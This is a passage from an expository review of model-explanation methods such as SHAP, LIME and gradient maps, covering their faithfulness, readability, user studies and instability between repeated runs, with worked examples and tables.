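Querying the model with the applicant's own form returns only the 31%. To find out more, a query-only method has to alter the form, and the altered forms may describe people who don't exist, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years in the job. Few or no training records resembled that person, so training did not constrain the model's output there to a sensible value. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that explanations then partly reflect predictions in regions where the model had little or no data. They expect the problem to be worst when the model relies on combinations of columns. Averaging also makes it worse if an impossible applicant counts as much as a realistic one. A model's owner can exploit the use of unrealistic forms to make the explanations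 of a biased model look harmless.

Checking whether columns are related is an obvious precaution, but the usual correlation coefficient only detects straight-line relationships, so two columns can have a correlation near zero and still depend strongly on each other. Molnar and colleagues recommend using at least one further measure that detects curved relationships, and suggest treating closely related columns as one group. If age and time in the job are grouped, for example, the program always copies them together.

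The conditional definition avoids impossible applicants but, as the income example showed, it credits columns that the model never uses. Molnar and colleagues use a common distinction between interventional explanations, which are true to the model, and conditional ones, which are true to the data. A developer looking for a fault wants an interventional explanation, and may even want to know how the model treats strange inputs. Someone who wants to learn what is associated with default in the population may prefer a conditional one. Conditional values also have an extra source of error because, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, a program typically has to approximate how the columns vary together.

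A method that looks inside the model can still have this problem. Interventional TreeSHAP, for example, mixes applicants with background records just as KernelSHAP does, only faster. But someone with access to the model's internals can also study what the model does with the original input alone.

### Gradients

For neural networks, methods that look inside the model usually calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each input value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every input value, takes about as much computation as a few queries, and involves no random draws. Model-agnostic methods can also avoid random draws, for example by querying a fixed list of coalitions of input values, but they need much more computation to obtain thousands of rates.

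The drawback of gradients is that computing them requires access to the network's internal numbers. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) lists well-known gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM as usable only with neural networks. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradients can also be misleading for neural networks. If a spam filter gives an email a 99.9% probability of being spam, a small change to any word barely changes the output, so every gradient is close to zero.

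Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving in small steps from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one and averaging the gradients along the way. The half-dark images in between are again inputs the network is unlikely to receive in use. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, so its results vary between runs unless someone fixes the random seed.

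A gradient map can be repeatable and still reveal little about the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit should use models that people can read directly, not black boxes that need explaining. Her central argument starts from a point that LIME's inventors had also made: a completely faithful explanation would amount to the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if one in ten is wrong, a user cannot know which ones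 to trust.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, so if one entry in a hundred contains a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one. She compares it with a machine-learned model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar true positive and false positive rates.

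COMPAS also shows how an explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear imitation of the score, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation can match the predictions while using different columns from the original. This criticism is fair for imitations fitted to existing records, but it has less force against a method that can query the model, changing race alone to see whether the score moves. The altered records may describe unlikely people, but they separate the effects of correlated columns.

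Rudin's central argument is similarly limited, because it applies to surrogates like LIME's, which are meant to reproduce the model's behaviour. An exact Shapley value is not meant to do that, and is true of the model but leaves most of it out. Rudin has a separate objection to incomplete explanations. She shows two heat maps of one photograph that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. They show which part of the image mattered, but not what the network did with it.

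Much then depends on whether readable models predict as well as black boxes. Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for tables with meaningful columns, and some recent evidence supports her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up one curve per column, each of which a reader can inspect. It scored 0.843, against 0.844 for the best black box, and processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that black box took about 19 minutes. Molnar and colleagues also cite credit-scoring research in which simple models were competitive.

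Across many tasks, the comparison is less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of prediction from tables, gives the explainable boosting machine a rating of 1,292 and LightGBM, a popular tree method, 1,532. The ratings work as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means winning 91% of comparisons, so LightGBM's 240-point lead means winning about 80%. The best method on each dataset had, on average, 8.3% lower error than LightGBM, 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine and 30.6% lower than linear models. The leading models have improved since then. On the larger leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), the average gap between Kumo-Tabular and the best method on each dataset is only 4.4%. Interpretable models are therefore less accurate on average, but not on every task, and a bank can only find out whether they are less accurate on its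 own data by training both kinds of model on it.

A readable model can also mislead. In a simulation by Lundberg and colleagues, the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. When that dependence was curved, a linear model fit it poorly and compensated by giving weight to irrelevant features. The weights correctly described how the model made its predictions, but they wrongly suggested that patients' outcomes depended on those features.

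Others defend imperfect explanations as useful. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately, by 4.7 percentage points, when the AI's output came with a heat map. They admit that other experiments found no benefit, or even harm. They also class such maps as specific to neural networks, so this result supports explaining black boxes, but not doing so without looking inside them. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test. But he confines his case to scientific models that are open to inspection, and an applicant refused by a bank cannot test its reasons by experiment.

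Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule fits the mixed evidence better, since it would show how large the accuracy gap is in each case. A bank that bought its model and has too few records to train another could not make the comparison itself, so the vendor would have to do it.

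## What makes an explanation readable, and what does readability leave out?

An attribution is readable because its units are familiar to the reader and it lists only the first few. Each of these choices also hides something about the model.

### Familiar units and short lists

A model's own inputs may mean nothing to the reader. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay that questions whether linear models are as clear as their reputation suggests, points out that a weight makes sense only to someone who knows what its input stands for. LIME avoids this problem by using units people can read, such as patches of an image, but its explanations cannot show anything those units cannot express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so greying out patches cannot isolate it. The explanation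 might highlight a hat or a car, and a reader might conclude that the model recognises old-fashioned objects. Adding a unit for the tint, which a program could switch to normal colour, would reveal the real reason, but someone would first have to suspect the tint.

Giving each feature a separate number also represents combinations poorly. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a neural network classified "This is not bad." as favourable, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the two together made the sentence favourable. Suppose a model gives the full sentence a 0.9 probability of being favourable, 0.4 without either word, 0.4 with only "not", and 0.1 with only "bad". The Shapley values are then 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad". A reader could easily take the 0.1 to mean that "bad" on its own slightly raises the probability, when it lowers it by 0.3.

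Treating "not bad" as a single unit, worth 0.5, removes the confusion. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group words by hand in this way and then estimates the groups' Shapley values with KernelSHAP. In the paper's worked example, a language model correctly advises a customer who dislikes raw meat not to eat at a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. With sentences as units, the two highest attributions went to the sentences containing these facts, but the user could not tell whether the answer depended on tartare being the only dish. When the user split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", these also received high attributions. A fidelity score, based on how the answer changes as the tool removes or restores the top-ranked words, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

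This user already knew the right reasoning and split the text where it should appear. Anyone who regroups the words until the result makes sense risks seeing their own reasoning instead of the model's. Boyle and colleagues display the fidelity score partly to guard against this.

Shortening the list creates a different problem, because it can leave out much of the difference it is meant to explain. Suppose that, of the 11 points separating the refused applicant from the average, debts account for 3, time in the job for 2, and the other eighteen columns for about a third of a point each. A list of four reasons, the most that the American commentary considers helpful, would cover only about half of the 11 points. Tiny differences would also decide which of the eighteen columns came third and fourth, which is why short lists magnify differences between runs.

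Even an explanation that lists every input can miss much of what the model does. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME to explain a model that predicts people's incomes, with all twelve columns included in each explanation. LIME's linear surrogate typically reproduced about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, and less than half for one explanation in five. A surrogate that allowed for combinations of columns could fit better but would be harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit for each explanation and showing it to the user. A loan officer could use this estimate to decide when to distrust an explanation, although the explanation itself would not improve.

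Readers differ widely in how much they can take in: some users found 41 rules too many, while others coped with 29,050. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Short linear models can also mislead. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees only the vaccination weight cannot tell whether the model includes those factors.

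### What readers can do with an explanation

Researchers often test understanding by forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Lage, Chen and colleagues used this test and two others in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) to find out which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote lists of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long on any question.

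Lage and colleagues found that each additional rule added about a second to the time people needed for a correct answer, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, and this effect was significant in both. A bank, for example, might define a "stretched borrower" as someone with high debts and a low income, and then use the term in several rules. In the study, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such conditions each time. Shorter wording therefore does not always make an explanation easier to use, especially if it relies on invented terms. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had used practice questions to exclude most of those who struggled.

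The best format also depends on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 people a list of weights, a decision tree or a mixture of both, each approximating a small neural network. Weights helped most with a model that rated wines, where the columns had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with one that classified mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People also predicted the model's output less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could look at it, but this difference did not appear with weights. A loan officer who learns how a model behaves from past explanations also relies on memory.

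Participants in both experiments found it harder to reason about changes to the input. In the wine and mushroom experiment, they were less accurate when they had to alter one column to reverse the prediction than when they only had to predict the output. Lage and colleagues also found lower accuracy when they asked whether changing one fact about an alien would change the answer. This matters because a refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. If an explanation attributes 9 points to debts, the applicant still has to work out how far the debts would have to fall, while a counterfactual explanation gives the amount.

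The largest experiments tested whether seeing inside a simple model helps people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four of them, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two or all eight of them, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Because the model was linear, the visible weights described it completely, so any misunderstanding had to come from the participant.

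People who saw a model with two visible weights predicted its outputs best. Those who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Understanding the two-weight model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its estimates no more closely than others followed those of the model with eight facts and hidden weights.

The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights, and so could have spotted the problem, corrected the estimate less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got the same result. They suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, where people gave their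 own estimate before seeing the model, the difference disappeared. In the fourth it returned, except among people who saw a warning that the layout was unusual. For a bank, this suggests that loan officers should judge a file before they see the explanation, and that software should flag unusual applicants.

An explanation of a black box may also be partly wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects readers. In the study, 200 people saw line graphs and predicted how an AI would classify each one. The classifier was simulated, so the researchers knew the true reason for every decision. A peak at a certain place meant class A and a dip there meant class B. The explanation was a coloured band meant to mark that place. Some participants saw the band in exactly the right position, while others saw it shifted to cover only 85%,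 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted another 20 without it.

People correctly predicted 69% of the decisions with a fully correct band, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The gap between the top two groups was too uncertain to interpret, but most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap. If other explanations behave similarly, giving up some fidelity for readability could reduce their usefulness more than it appears to. However, overlap on a graph differs from a surrogate's fit, so these percentages do not measure how useful a typical LIME explanation is.

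Even a perfect band helped only some people. Of the 51 people given one, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind the decisions. The band showed where to look but not what the classifier did with that part of the graph. Rudin made the same complaint about heat maps.

Ribeiro and colleagues report better results on an easier task. Non-experts could use LIME's short lists of words to pick which of two text classifiers would work better on new data. They could do this without predicting any outputs, just by noticing that words like "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with religion. Short lists seem to help people spot an absurd reason more than they help people learn how a model works.

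### Liking an explanation is different from understanding the model

Asking readers whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor guide to whether they do. Baer and colleagues also had participants rate the explanations. Among those with a fully correct band, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where predictions were little better than guesses, 40% and 37% still agreed. Participants' ratings were weakly to moderately correlated with their accuracy when the band was fully correct, and mostly uncorrelated otherwise. In practice, readers rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they cannot tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

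The evidence for CafGa is subjective in this sense. Ten people used the tool to build explanations. Four machine-learning practitioners then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and chose the one that best informed them about the model's logic and correctness. They chose the human-grouped explanation in 64% of comparisons and the automatic ones in 28% and 8%. The preference is plausible, since people divide a text at phrases that make sense to them. But there were only four judges, and Boyle and colleagues did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone predict the model's behavior.

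*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) measured both which explanations people found easiest to interpret and how well they could use them. The method replaces the usual image patches with connected shapes and labels them by size and geometry, so an explanation can refer to a large elongated shape or a small circle. In a study with 43 people, participants chose this method as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials, and the gradient method Grad-CAM in 15.2%. Participants also tried to name the object in a photograph from only the parts that an explanation had marked as important. They were correct 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, so the explanations they found easier to interpret did not help them identify objects more accurately.

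Even this second test is weak evidence of whether people understand the model, because it measures whether they can recognise an object from the marked parts. A method that always marked the outline of the main object would do very well, even if the network had based its decision on the background.

### Different units give different answers

The units used to describe an input affect how easy an explanation is to read, but they can also change the attribution itself, even when the model and the person being classified stay the same. Patel tested this by grouping exact ages into ranges, a common step in data preparation. The model was a set of 200 decision trees that used American census data to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. Patel left the trained model unchanged but replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before the model received it. With three ranges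 of equal width, for example, everyone under 41 became 29.

Patel reran LIME and KernelSHAP on the original data to measure their sampling noise, and compared it with the effect of the age ranges on explanations for 120 people. The comparison covered six versions, with three, five or ten ranges that were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its sampling noise across the six versions. LIME's changed by more than its sampling noise in only two versions, both with three ranges.

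LIME is not necessarily the safer choice. As a share of the total attribution, its number for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's, so random variation could hide a moderate effect. Patel also suggests that part of the contrast comes from how the two methods are defined. Any change in the prediction changes the sum of the Shapley values, so at least one column's number must change, whereas LIME's surrogate can reflect it by changing only its starting value.

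The usual checks on a model would not have revealed the change, since at most 5.8% of the 120 people got a different yes-or-no prediction. Depending on the version, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same prediction while their KernelSHAP attribution for age changed by more than noise would normally cause. The top-three list typically stayed exactly the same, so someone who reads only the names of the main reasons would notice no change, but comparing the size of age's contribution with that of occupation could lead to a different conclusion.

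KernelSHAP's attribution may correctly describe the model's response to the rounded ages it received. Patel proves that KernelSHAP would give exactly the same result for the original model if the person and the background records all had the rounded ages. But the reader sees a number labelled "age" and has no idea that someone rounded the ages first. Hwang and others, whose earlier paper Patel builds on, warned that a model's owner could exploit choices such as rounding to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

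For images, the units can determine whether an explanation is usable. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a neural network that sorts scanned documents into categories such as invoices, budgets and forms. LIME's usual patches work tolerably for photographs but cut a printed page into fragments of text and margin. The paper compared patches from two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with units suited to documents: text boxes found by a text-recognition program, and the squares of a grid.

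They ran LIME repeatedly on each page and measured how well the rankings of the units agreed, where 1 means the same order every time. To test fidelity, they blacked out the page and restored its units from most to least important, averaging the probability of the predicted category over the steps. A high average means the top units mattered. They also ran the reverse test, blacking out the most important units first, for which a low average is better.

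| Units | Agreement between runs | Restoring units (higher is better) | Removing units (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC patches | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, plus one unit for the rest of the page | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Text boxes did better than both kinds of patches on every measure, so readable units do not always reduce fidelity or reproducibility. LIME also remained model-agnostic, since choosing these units required knowledge of documents but not of the network. The grid gave the most repeatable rankings because LIME estimates only sixteen numbers for it, but a large square can combine an informative line of text with blank paper. Adding finer grids to the text boxes reduced agreement between runs, to 0.62 for the finest grid.

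In the last row of the table, adding one unit for the rest of the page cut the restoring score from 0.76 to 0.18, probably because LIME could then turn the blank paper black, producing images unlike any ordinary scan. The fidelity scores therefore partly measure how the network reacts to black areas, and comparisons between different sets of units are only approximate.

A more practical test is whether the explanation reveals a known fault. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that give away their category, and earlier research found that networks rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found 15 in which LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five units in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, further down the list than anyone would read. The patches had merged the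 small code with the paper around it. However, the comparison covers only documents where the text boxes had succeeded, so it leaves out any codes that only the patches would have identified.

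## Why do repeated runs disagree, and by how much?

The spam email is small enough to show exactly how sampling makes explanations vary. The exact Shapley values of its sentences are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. A program would normally use all six orders of the sentences, but suppose it draws a few at random, as it might for a form with twenty columns.

Only the relative order of A and B matters. If A comes before B, A scores 0.2 and B 0.4; otherwise A scores 0.6 and B nothing. C always scores 0.1. Both cases are equally likely, so each draw works like a coin toss. If A comes before B in a share $p$ of the drawn orders, the estimates are

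$$\hat\phi_A = 0.6 - 0.4p, \qquad \hat\phi_B = 0.4p, \qquad \hat\phi_C = 0.1.$$

The correct ranking is A, B, C. B ranks above A if $p$ is above 0.75, and below C if $p$ is below 0.25.

With two orders, $p$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Half of all runs therefore get the ranking wrong: a quarter put B first and a quarter put it last. With ten orders, B comes first if A precedes it in eight, nine or all ten of them. The probability of that is

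$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%.$$

B comes last just as often, so about 11% of runs are wrong.

| Random orders per run | Runs with a wrong ranking | Pairs of runs with different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 20.1% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Two runs disagree more often than a single run is wrong, because a mistake in either one is enough to make them differ. Experiments on real models usually compare runs with each other because nobody knows the exact values. A 20% disagreement rate therefore does not mean that 20% of the explanations are wrong.

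The typical error in B's value is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The ranking settles quickly here because the three values are far apart. If they were half as far apart, with the same noise, ranking them equally reliably would take about four times as many orders. If two values were equal, adding more orders would never settle which comes first.

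### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose one run draws ten orders and happens to get the exact values. In a second run, A precedes B eight times, and in a third, only twice. The table compares the second and third runs with the first.

| Estimates | Euclidean distance | Top-1 Jaccard distance | Top-2 Jaccard distance | Rank-biased overlap distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.28, B 0.32, C 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
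| A 0.52, B 0.08, C 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the attributions. It is the same in both rows because A and B each changed by 0.12.

Jaccard distance compares which units appear in two top-k lists, ignoring their order and the numbers assigned to them. It is one minus the fraction of all listed units that appear in both lists. If two top-3 lists share two units, they contain four different units in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Some researchers instead report Jaccard similarity, which is one minus the distance.

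Rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. For each depth $\ell$, it takes the share $A_\ell$ of units that the two rankings have in common down to that point. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink with depth. In the version used by Hwang and colleagues, with $d$ units and $r = 1 - 1/d$, the similarity is

$$(1-r)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} r^{\ell-1}A_\ell + r^d,$$

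and the distance is one minus that. Swapping first and second place in the email costs 0.33, three times as much as swapping second and third.

Which measure to use depends on what the reader sees. A developer who plots the attributions will care about Euclidean distance. A refused applicant usually gets only the names of the main reasons, and would notice a change only if it altered the list.

### LIME's extra problem with images

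LIME has sampling error too, because the LIME library draws different copies on each run unless the user supplies a seed. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested the effect on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers, and found that LIME's heat maps often changed when only the seed changed.

Bansal and colleagues scored the heat maps with a fidelity test that restores the most important pixels first. Changing the number of patches moved LIME's average score over the dataset about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the seed hardly matters, even though changing it could noticeably alter the explanation of an individual photograph.

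Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of LIME's variation on photographs to the weights it gives its copies. For images, LIME effectively flips a fair coin for every region, so a typical copy of a photograph with 20 regions keeps about ten. Tan and colleagues used the default kernel width of 0.25 and measured how far a copy is from the original by Euclidean distance. By their formula, a copy that lacks $m$ regions then has the weight

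$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{m}{0.25^2}\right) = e^{-16m}.$$

The weight is about 10⁻⁷ for a copy that lacks one region and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for one that lacks ten. Almost all the weight therefore belongs to copies that lack at most one region, which LIME almost never draws. Only 21 of the 2²⁰ possible copies are of this kind, or about 2 in 100,000. A run with 5,000 copies contains 0.1 of them on average, so about nine runs in ten contain none.

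Small weights can distort LIME's fit because the library adds a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls every coefficient towards zero and does not shrink with the weights. Without the penalty, shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change the fit, because ordinary least squares depends only on their relative sizes. Tan and colleagues work through a run of 1,000 copies in which none keeps 19 or more regions. The average weighted error should be about 10⁻⁷, but in such a run it is at most about 10⁻¹⁵, so the penalty dominates the fit and LIME returns coefficients close to zero.

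The ranking of these tiny coefficients is mostly due to chance. When the penalty dominates, each region's coefficient is roughly a weighted sum of the model's outputs for the copies that contain it. Each additional missing region divides a copy's weight by about nine million, so the few copies with the fewest missing regions determine the ranking almost entirely. Regions that happen to be in these copies rank above regions that are missing from them.

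Removing the penalty helped only slightly in the experiments, because too few copies had enough weight to determine so many coefficients. Removing the weights helped more when the kernel was narrow. Tan and colleagues propose drawing copies close to the original in the first place.

They measured the effect on 100 photographs with a standard image network, using ten seeds for each photograph and keeping the division into regions fixed so that only the copies could vary. With more than 2,000 copies and a width of 0.25, the average Jaccard similarity between top-20 lists was only about 0.4, which corresponds to about 11 shared regions out of 20. That is only moderately better than chance. For a photograph that LIME divides into 72 regions, such as one in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), two random lists of 20 would share five or six. The surrogate also explained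 almost none of the variation in the network's outputs, so the explanations were unfaithful as well as unstable.

However, the tiny weights depend on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because the original LIME paper recommends it for images. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the released library defaults to cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of ones and zeros. With cosine distance and the same width of 0.25, a copy that lacks half its regions has a weight of about 0.5, and a copy that lacks one region in 20 has a weight of about 0.995. These weights are large enough that the default 1,000 copies easily outweigh the penalty, which Garreau and Mardaoui leave out of their analysis. A user who keeps the defaults is therefore unlikely to have the penalty problem, but still has ordinary sampling error.

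Cosine distance also makes the explanation less local, since a half-erased photograph counts half as much as the intact one. Widening the kernel has a similar effect. Tan and colleagues found that it made LIME more stable, but the surrogate then describes a wider range of inputs. This can reverse a word's apparent influence. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) reports an experiment in which the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

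LIME draws copies of texts and tables differently, so nearby copies are less scarce for texts and matter less for tables. For a text, it first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely. If the text has 20 different words, one copy in 20 lacks exactly one word, or about 250 of the default 5,000 copies. For a table, the default kernel widens with the number of columns, so a typical copy still has a weight of about 0.6 even though it falls outside the applicant's range in three quarters of the columns.

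Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the penalty makes virtually no difference at these settings. But they usually ran LIME 100 times on each example and plotted the spread, because sampling made the ranking of the coefficients random. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, still list varying results between runs among LIME's limitations and cite studies going back to 2018.

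### How many copies would be enough?

Several researchers have proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. Each theorem gives a number of copies that is enough for the coefficients to lie, with a chosen probability, within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of their values with infinitely many copies. The table shows how that number grows with the number of units $d$ and the kernel width $\sigma$. In every row it also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

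| Version of LIME | Sufficient number of copies grows like |
|---|---|
| Text, without the penalty (Mardaoui and Garreau) | $d^9 e^{10/\sigma^2}$ |
| Images, cosine distance, without the penalty (Garreau and Mardaoui) | $d^7 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ |
| Images, Euclidean distance, with the penalty (Tan and colleagues, main text) | $d^9\, 2^{8d} e^{8/\sigma^2}$ |
| The same (Tan and colleagues, appendix) | $d^5\, 2^{4d} e^{4/\sigma^2}$ |

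The last two rows should state the same theorem, but Tan and colleagues print different exponents in the main text and the appendix. For 20 regions and a width of 0.25, the main text gives about 10¹¹⁵ copies and the appendix about 10⁵⁸, before accounting for constants and the required accuracy. The proof in the appendix gives the smaller number. The larger one is also valid, since any number of copies above a sufficient number is sufficient.

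These numbers are upper limits, so LIME may need fewer copies. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem for tables includes all the constants, so one can compare it with practice. For a model with twenty columns and outputs between 0 and 1, the theorem requires about 7 × 10²² copies at the default settings to keep the Euclidean error below 0.05 with 95% probability. Yet Garreau and von Luxburg checked its predictions in runs of 5,000 copies, and they consider it satisfactory for studying LIME in normal use. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that their bound for text requires an unreasonably large number of copies when the text is long or the kernel is narrow.

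For the same reason, comparing two upper limits cannot prove that one method needs more copies than another. Tan and colleagues calculate that far fewer copies are enough for their own method than for LIME, but their measurements are better evidence. Their method gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME's top-20 similarity was still about 0.4 after 2,000. An auditor who wants to know whether 5,000 copies are enough for one applicant will learn more by running LIME several times than by using any of these formulas.

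### Five runs of SHAP on the same person

Hwang and colleagues ran this kind of test on SHAP. They used two datasets on credit, one on diabetes and one on incomes from an American census survey. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, the tree method XGBoost, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network for tables. They then explained each model's prediction for every person in a test set five times, keeping the trained model fixed but drawing a new set of 100 background records for each run. Comparing every pair of runs gave ten comparisons per person.

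The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP and randomly chosen background records.

| Dataset | People explained | Columns | Pairs with different leading columns | Pairs with different top-3 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Census income | 9,192 | 8 | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

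On Give Me Some Credit, the top-ranked column changed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. For about two thirds of the people, at least one run ranked a different column first. The column with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in only 70% of individual runs, compared with 96–97% on German Credit and Diabetes. Rankings were generally more stable on smaller problems and with models other than the FT-Transformer, so 42.9% is worse than the typical rate. But Hwang and colleagues also found frequent changes to top-3 lists with a version of SHAP that samples orderings instead of coalitions.

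Repeated runs disagreed more often when the lists of reasons were longer. Hwang and colleagues tested the FT-Transformer on German Credit and averaged the results over four ways of choosing background records. Lists of two reasons differed in 14% of comparisons, lists of three in 26%, lists of four in 36% and lists of five in 46%. An American lender that gives four reasons would be in the 36% group. In another test, on heart-patient data with 278 columns, top-3 lists differed in about 80% of comparisons.

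Almost none of this disagreement showed up in Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues simulated random explanations to decide which distances counted as large. For Euclidean distance, they repeatedly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the columns at random, with most of it going to the same few columns each time. For rankings, they started from a common order and shuffled it slightly, so large rearrangements were rare. They varied the settings of both simulations and used the lowest resulting reference level as the threshold. With 100 or more background records, at most 0.2% of comparisons exceeded the Euclidean threshold for either neural network on any of the four datasets.

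The threshold for the top-3 lists is far stricter than the Euclidean threshold. It is below the smallest possible change, so any change in a list's members exceeds it. For ten columns, the formula from Hwang and colleagues puts the Euclidean threshold at about 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points of predicted probability. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations based on 100 random background records differed by only 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points on average from explanations based on all 36,000 training records, which is far below that threshold. Hwang and colleagues describe both thresholds as reference points, not tests of significance.

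The attributions on Give Me Some Credit were therefore fairly precise, yet the leading reason often changed, probably because the attributions were small and close together. Only 6.7% of the people in this dataset fell seriously behind on their payments, so most predictions are probably low, which leaves little to divide among the features. Most of the explanations behind the 42.9% figure would then be for people a bank would accept. Refused applicants may have larger attributions and more stable reasons, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

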